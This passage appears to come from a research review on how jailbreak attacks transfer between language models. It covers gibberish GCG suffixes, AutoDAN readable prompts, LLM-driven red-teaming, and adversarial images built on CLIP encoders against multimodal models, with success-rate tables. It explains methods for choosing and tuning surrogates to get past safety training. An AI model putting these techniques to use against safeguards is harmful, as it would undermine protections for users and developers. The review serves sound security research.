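Meade and colleagues found much clearer differences when they compared models by type of safety training. Llama 2, Gemma and Starling had preference optimisation, which trains a model on judgements about which of its answers are better. Vicuna, Guanaco and Koala had only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers.

The comparison of the methods at one size uses three copies of the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has had no chat training, each fine-tuned differently. One copy learned from the answers of the official Llama 2 7B chat model, another from a dataset that included a few hundred safety examples, and the third from examples that a language model generated by following written guidelines. The table gives the share of harmful answers on five sets of harmful requests, without any trigger.

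| Model (all 7 billion parameters) | Harmful answers without a trigger |
|---|---|
| Official Llama 2 chat model | 0.0% |
| Trained on the official model's answers | 0.2% |
| Trained on data with safety examples | 2.1% |
| Trained on self-generated data | 4.8% |

The first two models look almost equally safe without a trigger. But GCG found effective triggers for all three fine-tuned models within its first few steps, while its search on the official chat model was slower and much less successful. Triggers from other models also transferred better to some of the fine-tuned models, especially the one trained with safety examples. Almost nothing transferred to the official model when Meade and colleagues tried 21 different sets of surrogates.

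These models have the same number of parameters and the same pre-training, so the difference must come from their safety training. If a developer trained its small models with supervised fine-tuning alone and its large ones with preference optimisation, suffixes would transfer better to the small models, and size could easily be mistaken for the cause.

A suffix can work on almost any request to the surrogate and still fail on every request to a different model. For four models without preference optimisation, triggers that Meade and colleagues had built on 25 requests worked even better on 25 others from the same collection. They also worked on requests about quite different subjects, such as hate speech.

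### Ten thousand suffixes per model

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, avoided the problem of too few suffixes by using GCG to build 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, changing only the random seed. They did this on Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 13B. They then tried each model's 10,000 suffixes on the other 99 requests to the same model, which gave 990,000 results per model. A larger language model judged the answers, and its verdicts agreed with a human's on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000.

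Transfer between requests was most common on Qwen 2.5 3B and much rarer on Llama 3.2 1B, with Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 13B in between. It did not steadily rise or fall with model size. In a separate test on Llama 3.2 1B with 20 requests, only 1.4% of 40,000 request-suffix pairs succeeded. Some suffixes failed on the request they were built for but worked on others, so a study that discards suffixes that fail on the surrogate could miss attacks that transfer.

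To explain why some suffixes transfer, Ball and colleagues looked at the models' activations, the numbers that pass between layers as a model processes text. Earlier research had found a direction in activation space linked to refusal. Researchers calculate it by subtracting the average activation for a set of harmless requests from the average for a set of harmful ones. Adding this vector $v$ to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model refuse less.

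Let $a$ be the activation for a request on its own and $a'$ the activation for the same request with a suffix. Ball and colleagues used three statistics:

- Refusal connectivity, $a \cdot v$, measures how strongly the request on its own activates the refusal direction.
- Suffix push, $a \cdot v - a' \cdot v$, measures how far the suffix moves the activation away from refusal.
- Orthogonal shift measures how far the suffix moves the activation in directions perpendicular to $v$.

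They then fitted a logistic regression for each model to predict whether a suffix would work on a request it was not built for. The regression also accounted for differences in success among requests and among suffixes that the three statistics don't explain. A coefficient of 1 means that raising a statistic by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, with the other two at their averages. The last column gives the share of the variation that the three statistics and their interactions explain.

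| Model | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.18 (not significant) | 1.06 | 0.53 | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 | 69% |
| Llama 2 7B | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 | 59% |
| Vicuna 13B | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 | 50% |

A stronger push away from refusal made success more likely on every model. On Qwen, increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 21. How similar two requests were in meaning mattered much less, explaining at most 5% of the variation in a separate regression.

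The coefficients for refusal connectivity and orthogonal shift fall steadily from the smallest model to the largest. This decline cannot be attributed to size, because the four models also differ in their developers, release dates and safety training. Vicuna, which has the most extreme values, is the only one of the four trained by supervised fine-tuning alone.

Changing the search gave some evidence that the statistics contribute to success. When Ball and colleagues added a term to the GCG loss that rewarded suffixes for pushing away from refusal, the success rate on Llama 3.2 1B rose from 1.4% to 2.1%. A similar term for orthogonal shift raised it from 1.5% to 2.7% in a smaller test. Too much weight on either term lowered the rate below its starting value. The gains are small in absolute terms, and the tests cover only the smallest model.

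### From Llama 3.2 to Qwen and back

Ball and colleagues tested transfer between one pair of models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Suffixes transferred better from Llama to Qwen than from Qwen to Llama. Based on size alone, this would suggest that attacks transfer more easily from small models to large ones.

They describe the pair differently, as a more aligned model (Llama) and a less aligned one (Qwen). This fits the results within each model, since Qwen was also much easier to attack with its own suffixes. The asymmetry could come entirely from Qwen being an easier target for reasons unrelated to parameter count. The *AnchorRep* results for Mistral and NeuralChat showed a similar gap.

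Without a third model for comparison, the test can't show whether Llama 3.2 makes better suffixes or Qwen is weaker. The two models also have different tokenizers, which may have reduced transfer in both directions.

For suffixes moved from Llama to Qwen, the regression results were similar to those for Qwen's own suffixes. A greater push away from Qwen's refusal direction made success more likely (coefficient 1.34). For suffixes moved from Qwen to Llama, no coefficient was significant, probably because almost none of them worked. Suffix push explains why a suffix transferred, but it depends on the target's internals, so an attacker who has only the surrogate can't measure it or use it to choose a surrogate.

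### Two surrogates and six targets

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) includes a transfer matrix for models of nearly equal size, which gives an idea of how much transfer can vary when there is no size gap. The attack keeps a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary for each position in the suffix. It uses the gradient to adjust all of them at once, instead of swapping one token at a time, and finally picks the most probable token at each position. The updates use exponentiated gradient descent, which multiplies the probabilities instead of adding to them, so they stay positive and only need rescaling to sum to 1.

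The study used 200 harmful requests, 50 from each of four collections, and counted an answer as harmful only if two automated judges agreed that it was. The table gives success rates over all 200 requests. The last row shows direct attacks, in which the attacker has the target's weights. All the open models have about 7 billion parameters.

| Surrogate ↓ / Target → | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Falcon | Mistral | MPT | GPT-3.5 |
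|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2** | – | 23.0% | 20.5% | 47.0% | 26.5% | 21.0% |
| **Vicuna** | 16.5% | – | 24.5% | 49.0% | 29.0% | 20.0% |
| **Direct attack** | 20.5% | 31.5% | 50.5% | 60.0% | 45.5% | – |

The choice of surrogate made little difference. For the four targets that both surrogates attacked, the rates differed by at most 4 points, which could be due to chance with 200 requests. The choice of target mattered much more. With Llama 2 as the surrogate, rates ranged from 20.5% on Falcon to 47.0% on Mistral, a model of the same size.

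These rates include many attacks that failed on the surrogate. Direct attacks on Llama 2 succeeded on 41 of the 200 requests, while suffixes from Llama 2 succeeded on 94 of the same requests when used against Mistral. So at least 53 of the successes on Mistral were on requests where the attack had failed on Llama 2.

Some of these successes may not be due to the suffix, because Biswas and colleagues did not subtract the rate of harmful answers without one. Meade and colleagues found that, with no trigger, Vicuna 7B gave harmful answers to 35% of the requests in one of the four collections. Suffixes from Llama 2 had a 24% success rate on Vicuna for requests from that collection. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they show that a transfer rate can consist largely of answers the target would have given anyway.

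This cannot explain the 16.5% success rate from Vicuna to Llama 2, since the official Llama 2 model gave no harmful answers without a trigger when Meade and colleagues tested it. Triggers from Vicuna 7B also had no effect on Llama 2 7B in their tests. The results may differ because the studies used different search methods or judges.

Biswas and colleagues had limited success transferring suffixes to GPT-4o mini and several Claude models. They suggest that newer safety training or architectures may be responsible. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the sizes of these models, so this result does not show whether larger targets resist suffixes better.

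### Direct attacks on larger models

If a target model's size affects how vulnerable it is, the effect should also appear when the attacker has the target's own weights. If larger language models are harder to attack directly, a suffix from a smaller model is less likely to work on them. The closest comparisons are between separate studies, and their results conflict.

Biswas and colleagues used GCG to attack Vicuna 7B and succeeded on 24% of 50 requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Du and colleagues used the same method on Vicuna 13B, from the same release, and succeeded on 71% of the collection's 100 requests, so the larger model looks far more vulnerable. For Llama 2, the larger model looks safer. Biswas and colleagues succeeded with GCG on 13.5% of requests to the 7B version, while Meade and colleagues found a 4.0-point gain for the 13B version.

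Neither comparison isolates the effect of model size. Du and colleagues used a different judge from Biswas and colleagues, and the two groups' searches may not have run for the same number of steps. Meade and colleagues required one trigger to work on 25 requests at once, which is harder than finding a separate suffix for each request.

The ranking of models can also depend on the attack, even within one study. Du and colleagues tested three undefended models as a baseline for their defence. Probe, a variant of GCG, uses a much smaller model, such as GPT-2, to discard weak candidates before testing the rest on the target. JSAA searches by making random changes instead of using gradients.

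| Attack | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 28% | 7% | 71% |
| Probe | 21% | 6% | 64% |
| JSAA | 94% | 85% | 77% |

Vicuna 13B, the largest model, was the easiest to attack with GCG and the hardest with JSAA. The two gradient searches almost always failed on Llama 3 8B, but JSAA succeeded against it on 85% of requests. A low GCG success rate may therefore mean that gradients are a poor guide for attacking that model, just as gradient masking can make an image classifier look robust. Suffixes from another surrogate, or readable prompts, might still work on it.

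Du and colleagues' models come from three developers and had different safety training, so their results can't isolate the effect of size either. Meade and colleagues tested transfer in both directions between two sizes of Llama 2 and between two sizes of Gemma, both safety-trained families. They found no consistent transfer, but their attack hardly worked on Llama 2 13B even when they built the trigger on that model. A clearer test would need a family whose models all had the same safety training, an attack strong enough to succeed on each of them, and enough random seeds to average out random variation in the search.

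## Readable prompts across language-model sizes

An attacker can also use ordinary language to try to get past a chat model's safety training. The prompt might ask the model to play a character, place the request inside a story, or demand the answer in an unusual format. Researchers call any prompt, readable or not, a "jailbreak" if it makes a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

Readable prompts plausibly transfer across size gaps better than gibberish suffixes because they work through their meaning, and any capable model has learned roughly what a story or a character is. A gibberish suffix may depend on quirks of its surrogate, much as an image attack can overfit to its surrogate.

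A readable prompt may also work only on a target capable enough to follow it. A small model might lose track of a complicated role that a large one plays easily, so such prompts would transfer better from small models to large ones than from large to small. But capability can protect the target, because a model that understands a prompt better is more likely to recognise its purpose.

### Two kinds of prompt from one surrogate

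Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of prompt in *AutoDAN*. They built both on Vicuna 7B and tested them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, hosted on Microsoft Azure.

GCG, the usual search for gibberish suffixes, swaps tokens anywhere in a string of fixed length, while AutoDAN builds the prompt from left to right, one token at a time. At each position it makes a shortlist of candidates, then gives each candidate $x$ the score

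$$w \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{request}, \text{prompt so far}, x) + \log p(x \mid \text{request}, \text{prompt so far})$$

The first term measures how likely the surrogate is to give the unwanted answer if the prompt continues with $x$. The second measures how natural $x$ is as the next token, and $w$ sets the balance between them. The first term determines the choice when many tokens would sound natural, because their log-probabilities are close together, but the second determines it when only one token fits, which keeps the text readable.

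Zhu and colleagues built each prompt on 25 harmful requests and tested it on 25 others. The table gives success rates for AutoDAN, GCG, and a version of GCG that penalises unnatural text. The rates on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 appear to cover all attempts, including those on requests where the prompt had failed on Vicuna.

| Model | GCG | GCG with penalty | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B (surrogate) | 96.4% | 86.9% | 88.0% |
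| GPT-3.5 | 16.7% | 12.2% | 66.1% |
| GPT-4 | 0.0% | 5.0% | 29.4% |

GCG had the highest success rate on the surrogate, Vicuna, but its rate fell by more than half on GPT-3.5 and to zero on GPT-4. AutoDAN did slightly worse than GCG on Vicuna and far better on both targets. This is consistent with GCG's suffixes having overfitted Vicuna.

Results for the penalised version of GCG suggest that making a suffix somewhat less strange is not enough. Zhu and colleagues measured strangeness by perplexity, which is high for text that a language model predicts poorly. On Vicuna, the penalty reduced the suffixes' perplexity from about 288,000 to 1,143, but the median for ordinary user prompts was 126. AutoDAN's prompts had a perplexity of 12.

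Although the search rewarded only readability and success on the surrogate, many of AutoDAN's prompts resembled strategies people had already discovered, such as setting the request in a fictional world or giving very detailed instructions about the answer's format. This supports the idea that readable prompts work through their meaning, but it doesn't prove it, because AutoDAN's prompts differ from GCG's in other ways, including length. GCG's suffixes always had 20 tokens, while AutoDAN's prompts could grow to more than 200 and typically reached their highest success rate within 50.

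Azure's input filter can't explain AutoDAN's lead over GCG in this experiment, because it let through a smaller share of AutoDAN's prompts (79.4%) than of GCG's (90.0%). Among the prompts that passed, 83% of AutoDAN's and 19% of GCG's succeeded on GPT-3.5.

Zhu and colleagues set a perplexity filter to flag 10% of ordinary user prompts. It stopped every GCG suffix built on Vicuna for 25 requests, even when the target was Vicuna itself, while AutoDAN's success rate stayed at 88%. If a commercial service uses such a filter, researchers may wrongly attribute the failure of a gibberish suffix to the size or training of the model behind it.

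To judge success, Zhu and colleagues mostly checked whether the answer began with one of a list of refusal phrases. Compared with their own reading of 600 answers, this check overestimated success by 15% on GPT-3.5 and 9% on GPT-4. If these figures are percentage points, most of GCG's 16.7% success rate on GPT-3.5 could be judging error. An error of that size can't explain all of AutoDAN's lead, but it may explain part of it, because a prompt that asks for a story can draw a harmless answer that is neither a refusal nor what the attacker wanted.

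The transfer test shows that readable prompts from a 7-billion-parameter model can work on much more capable models. It does not show that the size gap caused GCG's suffixes to fail, because it used only one surrogate and the sizes of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are unknown. Meade and colleagues found that gibberish suffixes often failed to transfer even between models of about 7 billion parameters.

### Which prompts transfer between 20 open models

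Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, covered a much wider range of sizes. They tested 33 kinds of jailbreak on 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Transfer was more likely when the prompt worked strongly on the surrogate and when the surrogate and target had similar internal activations on harmless prompts.

The study's main analysis averages the two directions of transfer, so it can't show whether prompts transfer more easily from small to large models than from large to small. The similarity between two models, like gradient alignment in image models, is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why transfer would be easier in one direction.

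Prompts that ask the model to adopt a persona transferred far more often than prompts that hide the request in a cipher. Angell and colleagues suggest that prompts in natural language exploit representations that models share, while ciphers rely on quirks of particular models.

Another possible reason is that a model must be able to decode a cipher before the prompt can work. In a study of encoded requests, Huang, Li and Tang found that weaker models often failed to produce harmful answers because they lacked the ability, while stronger ones refused more consistently. A prompt may therefore fail on a small model because the model is less capable, not because it is safer. Cipher prompts might also work best on mid-sized models, just as attack success has peaked at a middle size for some image surrogates, though for a different reason.

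Angell and colleagues then tested whether making a surrogate more similar to its target improves transfer. They trained the surrogate on the target's answers to harmless requests (distillation) and on the surrogate's own refusals of harmful requests, to preserve its safety training. Similarity rose most, from 0.28 to 0.42, when they trained Qwen 2.5 14B on the answers of a Gemma 2 model. Before this training, values above 0.5 were rare among the 20 models.

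The first test measured how often jailbreaks from a fixed collection succeeded on the target, counting for each surrogate only the prompts whose strength on it exceeded a threshold. The success rate rose during distillation for all three pairs of models and at every threshold.

Different prompts passed the threshold in this test, but the collection of prompts and the target stayed the same, so no prompt became stronger against the target. The result shows that a distilled surrogate better predicts which prompts will work on the target. This would help an attacker choose among known prompts without building new ones.

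In the second test, GCG generated new attacks on each surrogate before and after distillation. The suffixes from distilled surrogates transferred better at every threshold. GCG's suffixes are usually gibberish, yet they transferred better when the two models became more alike, so they must exploit at least some features that the models share. This complicates the contrast between attacks that rely on meaning and attacks that rely on one model's quirks.

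The evidence that similarity itself causes transfer is weaker. Similarity rose sharply early in distillation and then levelled off, but transfer did not follow the same pattern. Angell and colleagues think this is because they measured similarity at one layer, while attack success depends on the whole model. Distillation may also have taught the surrogate the target's habits of answering. They wrote in the abstract of the 2025 preprint that similarity "causally" increases transfer, but used "systematically" in the abstract of the 2026 conference version.

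A theoretical result suggests that attacks can transfer between models without similar internal representations. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) considers two networks that give the same output for every input but represent the inputs differently. Any altered input that fools one must also fool the other. An attack that directly changes the first network's internal activations need not work on the second, and the paper's attacks of this kind on language models failed to transfer. The distinction between changing inputs and changing activations can't explain why readable prompts and gibberish suffixes transfer differently, because both are changes to the input.

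### Shared ancestry and training data

When Angell and colleagues distilled Llama 3 8B into a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the similarity between the two hardly changed. They suggest that smaller members of a family are often distilled from larger ones or trained on the same data, so the two models were already about as similar as distillation could make them.

Jailbreaks may transfer easily between models of different sizes in the same family because the models share an origin, so readable prompts might have little advantage there. A comparison that includes many models from the same family could make transfer look less sensitive to size than it is between unrelated models.

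The link can survive further training. *One Leak Away* (2025) studied models that other developers had fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B Chat. It trained classifiers on the original model's activations to predict which jailbreaks would transfer to a fine-tuned version that was not used to train the classifiers. Classifiers using activations from about the 15th layer onwards were right at least about 75% of the time. How much better that is than guessing depends on the share of prompts that transferred, but the result suggests that an attacker who has the original model can learn something about models fine-tuned from it.

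Vicuna's training data may also have affected transfer in the AutoDAN experiment. Its developers trained it on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, so it may have learned some of GPT-3.5's ways of responding. This would help both kinds of prompt to transfer, but it might help readable prompts more if the two models are alike mainly in how they respond to a prompt's meaning.

### Hand-written prompts for factual questions

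Outside jailbreaking, readable prompts do not always transfer better. In *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) compared prompts on 15 older models with 60 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Their task involves no refusals. The model completes a fact, such as where a person was born, and the prompt indicates which kind of fact is wanted.

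Some of the prompts were short phrases written by people. Others came from AutoPrompt, which found five tokens for each kind of fact using a gradient search closely related to the one Wallace and colleagues used for triggers. AutoPrompt's prompts averaged 32.6% accuracy on the model used for the search, while the hand-written prompts averaged 22.0%.

The next table compares the two on models not used in the search. It covers the three surrogates for which Rakotonirina and colleagues report full transfer results. The averages are calculated from those results and exclude the surrogate itself.

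| Surrogate for the machine-made prompts | Machine-made prompts, other 14 models | Hand-written prompts, same 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (110 million parameters) | 25.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-2 Medium (345 million) | 19.0% | 22.6% |
| T5-large (770 million) | 17.2% | 21.6% |

Machine-made prompts beat hand-written ones by 4 points when tuned on the smallest of these surrogates, but trailed them by about 4 points when tuned on the others. Nobody had tuned the hand-written prompts on any of the models, so they could not overfit to a surrogate, and their accuracy depended only on the target.

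Rakotonirina and colleagues also tested a method that starts with hand-written prompts, adds variants by paraphrasing and text mining, and keeps the prompts that perform best on a given model. These prompts transferred worse than AutoPrompt's, so readability alone does not guarantee transfer.

For the machine-made prompts, the loss in accuracy on other models grew with the size of the surrogate (correlation 0.6). The researchers had no clear explanation for this. With only 15 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.85. The two largest models were both versions of GPT-2, where the search worked poorly even when its prompts were tested on the same model, so the correlation may partly reflect how hard the search was on GPT-2's design.

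The effect of the target's capability is clearer with the hand-written prompts, whose accuracy rose with each increase in model size in all five families.

| GPT-2 version | Hand-written prompts | AutoPrompt, built on the same model |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million parameters | 7.2% | 11.4% |
| 345 million | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| 774 million | 15.5% | 12.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 17.0% | 15.4% |

A larger model may follow an ordinary sentence better or may know more facts, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Similarly, a jailbreak prompt might work on a larger model because that model can both follow the instructions and produce the answer. But the models in this experiment had no safety training, which might otherwise have reduced success on larger models.

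Rakotonirina and colleagues also asked whether the prompts that transfer best are closer to English. Prompts found by searching with BERT-base and T5-large together transferred better than those found with BERT-base alone, and the share of real English words rose from 81.7% to 86.0%. Prompts from another pair of models contained 88.6% real words but didn't transfer noticeably better. Real words may help because different tokenizers split them more consistently than invented strings, but they aren't enough to ensure better transfer.

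### A language model as the attacker

In the experiments so far, the attacker finished the prompt before using it on the target. Many readable jailbreaks are made differently: one language model writes a prompt and revises it based on the target's replies. Success then depends largely on how well the attacking model writes and adapts prompts. The attack doesn't exploit a weakness in that model's weights, so the model is not a surrogate in the sense used for transfer.

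Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how the outcome of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) depends on the difference in capability between attacker and target. They tested more than 600 pairs, using 22 open models as attackers and 29 models as targets. They had removed the attackers' safety training so that none would refuse to take part.

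Panfilov and colleagues tested each pair on 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. The attacker had up to 25 attempts per request, and a request counted as a success if any attempt worked. The researchers used four attack methods and kept the highest success rate for each pair. They measured capability by the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects.

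More capable models were better attackers, with average success rising almost in a straight line with their MMLU-Pro score. They were also harder targets. For each target, Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts success from the capability gap:

$$\mathrm{logit}(\text{success rate}) = k\,\delta + b, \qquad \delta = \mathrm{logit}(a) - \mathrm{logit}(t)$$

Here $a$ and $t$ are the MMLU-Pro scores of the attacker and the target, as fractions, and $\mathrm{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The gap $\delta$ is positive when the attacker is more capable and negative when the target is. The curve is S-shaped, so the success rate changes fastest in the middle and flattens near 0% and 100%.

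The median curve, with $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$, gives these predictions (the scores are invented).

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap, δ | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | +0.81 | 65% |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 31% |
| 40% | 60% | −0.81 | 10% |

An attacker as capable as its target succeeds on about a third of requests. The predicted success rate falls from 65% when the attacker scores 20 points above its target to 10% when it scores 20 points below. Measured success fell gradually as the target's score approached the strongest attacker's score of about 62%, and quickly once the target was more capable than that attacker. No success rate exceeded 20% when the gap was below −3.5.

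The capability gap between two models can differ from their size gap. MMLU-Pro scores tend to rise with parameter count within a family, but a recent small model can outscore an older, larger one. Four early Meta models (Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B, and Llama 3 8B) also resisted attacks much better than expected from their scores. Panfilov and colleagues suspect heavy safety training is the reason, and they left these models out of the median curve. As with gibberish suffixes, safety training can matter more than a tenfold difference in parameters.

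Attacker models' success correlated more strongly with their scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than with their science scores. This fits the view that readable attacks depend on meaning and persuasion. But more capable models score higher on almost every test, so the difference in correlation doesn't show which skill matters.

The results also depend on the attack method and the judge. With stronger methods, attackers could succeed against targets further above them in capability. Each attack uses a language model as a judge, which scores the target's replies and gives the attacker feedback. When Panfilov and colleagues used a more capable judge in one of the methods, the share of requests with at least one success in 25 attempts stayed about the same, but the success rate of the single prompt that the judge ranked highest went up. A study that counts only the top-ranked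 prompt could therefore credit the attacker with an improvement that came from the judge.

A separate judge decided the final results, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Angell and colleagues found that weaker judges often count an answer as harmful just because the model did not refuse. Small targets may give many useless answers without refusing, so a weak judge could make them look more vulnerable than they are.

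### Reasoning models as targets

More than 150 of the pairs had closed models as targets, including reasoning models from OpenAI and Google, which work through a problem at length before answering. All of these closed reasoning models outscored every attacker. The curve fitted to the open Qwen2.5 family closely predicted the success rates of attacks on them, although it was fitted without their data.

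That is good evidence that the relationship extends to more capable models, but the reasons may differ. A closed model's developer may have added safety training or filters that the open models lack, and reasoning may help a model recognise a harmful request. Panfilov and colleagues cite earlier work showing that attacks succeed less often when a model uses more computation for reasoning.

They also used the median curve to forecast a human attacker's success rate, assuming an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%. By the same formula, the rate would be 89% against a target that scores 62% and 11% against one that scores 95%. A person may do better than this, since people learn from each attempt and apply what they discover to later requests.

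These results don't show how well a readable prompt transfers from a cheap model to a reasoning model, because each attacker adapted its prompts to the target. Panfilov and colleagues cite evidence that some strategies people discovered transfer strongly between models, but also that attack models trained to jailbreak one particular target often do poorly against newer ones.

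## Small image encoders as surrogates for multimodal models

A multimodal language model accepts images as well as text. Attackers who want one to misread an image often build the attack on a surrogate, an image encoder that turns images into embeddings representing their content but cannot generate text. A common encoder has about 90 million parameters, while some target models have 90 billion or more. The attacks often transfer despite this thousandfold difference in size.

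### The encoder inside the target

Most multimodal models with a published design have an image encoder of their own. It turns the picture into vectors, a small connector converts these into the form the language model expects, and the language model reads them together with the user's text. If $f_T$ is the target's encoder and $h$ is everything after it, the answer to an image $x$ is

$$\text{answer} = h\big(f_T(x)\big)$$

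Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a dog until the target's image encoder $f_T$ gives nearly the same output as it does for a photograph of a cat. The language model $h$, which receives this output, then describes a cat, however many parameters it has. The attacker only needs a surrogate that resembles $f_T$, so the size gap that matters may be the one between the surrogate and $f_T$.

A surrogate much smaller than a multimodal model can still be close in size to that model's image encoder. Mistral's Pixtral Large has about 124 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are in its image encoder. One widely used surrogate, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, is an image encoder trained to match pictures with their captions. It has about 300 million parameters, so Pixtral Large is about 400 times larger, but Pixtral's encoder is only about three times larger. In names like ViT-L/14, the letter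 gives the size of the vision transformer (B for base, L for large, then H, g and bigG) and the number gives the width of its patches in pixels.

The surrogate is sometimes the same network as the target's image encoder, which leaves no size gap between the two. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) builds its attacks on CLIP ViT-L/14, which is also the image encoder in two of its targets, the open models LLaVA and OpenFlamingo. Among its other targets, BLIP-2 uses the related EVA-CLIP, and Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL use encoders of other designs. An attack on LLaVA from this surrogate is close to a direct attack, because the attacker has the weights of LLaVA's image encoder. Testing only on models like LLaVA would overestimate how well the attacks transfer to models with different encoders.

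*Robust CLIP* (2024) tested the role of the encoder by replacing it in OpenFlamingo 9B and LLaVA-1.5 7B, which have different language models and connectors but the same kind of encoder. With the original encoders, adversarial images built on either model with a perturbation budget of 4/255 also spoiled the other's captions. The attacks stopped transferring when the paper swapped in encoders fine-tuned on attacked images to resist such perturbations. The rest of each model still had the same design, so the original transfer must have depended on the encoder.

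*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) repeated the test in both directions with attacks computed through the whole surrogate, and also found that hardening the encoder protects against transfer. The protection may be weaker if the attacker's surrogate also has a hardened encoder. *Robust CLIP* used attack images made on models with ordinary encoders, and *Defense That Attacks* found that adversarially trained classifiers lose most of their protection when the surrogate is also adversarially trained.

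### Moving an image's embedding

The attacker picks a second picture that shows what the target should see. Call it the goal image, $x_{\text{goal}}$. With a surrogate encoder $f_S$ and a perturbation $\delta$, the attack looks for

$$\max_{\delta}\; \cos\big(f_S(x+\delta),\, f_S(x_{\text{goal}})\big) \quad \text{with no pixel changed by more than } \epsilon$$

The search uses the same small gradient steps as an attack on a classifier, but it aims for a goal image rather than a label or specific wording. If the target model's encoder also places the altered photograph near the goal image, the target model describes the goal image.

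*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) used public encoders such as CLIP in this way against models such as MiniGPT-4. Because CLIP also embeds text, the paper considered moving the image's embedding towards that of a sentence. It warned that models like CLIP may treat a sentence as an unordered bag of words, which makes image-text similarity a poor guide for the attack. Later attacks mostly match images with images.

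A close match on the surrogate does not guarantee transfer. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of matching an attacked picture to the picture it is meant to be mistaken for. Matching the whole pictures gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success on commercial models, a sign that the attack had overfitted. In earlier attacks that failed, the perturbation was spread almost evenly over the picture and had no recognisable detail. The target models often detected that something was wrong, and they gave vague descriptions such as "blurry" or "abstract" in 6% to 76% of the failed attacks, depending on the attack and the model.

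Li and colleagues instead match random parts of the altered photograph, enlarged to full size, with the goal image or parts of it. This forces the perturbation to contain recognisable pieces of the goal in many places. Their attack, M-Attack, fooled GPT-4o on 95 of 100 images with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

The same group then looked at why the method was unstable. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a vision transformer's gradient changes almost completely when the crop moves. Two crops that shared less than 80% of their combined area had gradients with a cosine similarity below 0.1. Moving the crop changes which pixels fall into each patch, which alters everything the network computes afterwards. The convolutional ResNet-50 did not have this problem. Jiang and Chen had found that the gradient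 of a ViT-B/16 classifier was very stable when pixel values changed slightly, so a vision transformer's gradient may be stable under noise but not under shifts.

The remedy resembles the averaging over noisy copies that Wu and colleagues used on classifiers. If the gradient for one crop has variance $\sigma^2$, and the crop-specific parts of two gradients have an average correlation of $\rho$, the average over $K$ crops has a variance of at most

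$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

If the correlation were 0.1, ten crops would reduce the variance to 19% of its original value, and no number of crops could reduce it below 10%. The improved attack, M-Attack-V2, raised the similarity between gradients at successive steps from about zero to about 0.2.

### Twelve encoders against nine multimodal models

In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) created one set of altered images using 12 open CLIP-style encoders together as surrogates, then tested the images on nine multimodal models. The encoders range from ViT-B/32, with about 88 million parameters, to ViT-bigG/14, with about 1.8 billion, so they are not all small. Judging by the usual sizes of these designs, all 12 together have roughly 5 billion parameters, fewer than the smallest target.

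Each attack altered 100 photographs to make the target model describe one of five objects: a cat, a car, a ship, a deer or a bird. The table gives the share of all attacked images for which the target model's description mentioned the chosen object. The averages over the five objects are calculated from the published rates.

| Target | Parameters | Cat, 8/255 | Cat, 16/255 | Five objects, 8/255 | Five objects, 16/255 |
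|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 7 billion | 54% | 96% | 44% | 84% |
| Llama-3.2 90B | 90 billion | 48% | 88% | 38% | 79% |
| Pixtral Large | 124 billion | 49% | 88% | 39% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | not published | 58% | 99% | 47% | 86% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | not published | 68% | 99% | 50% | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | not published | 56% | 91% | 38% | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | not published | 40% | 92% | 32% | 78% |
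| Hunyuan-Vision | not published | 58% | 95% | 47% | 84% |
| Qwen-VL Plus | not published | 75% | 98% | 58% | 86% |

Among the three models with a known size, the two large ones were slightly more resistant to the attacks. The average success rate was about 5 points lower at 90 billion parameters than at 7 billion, at either budget. The choice of object mattered far more. At a budget of 16/255, the average success rate over all nine models was 94% for a cat and 51% for a car.

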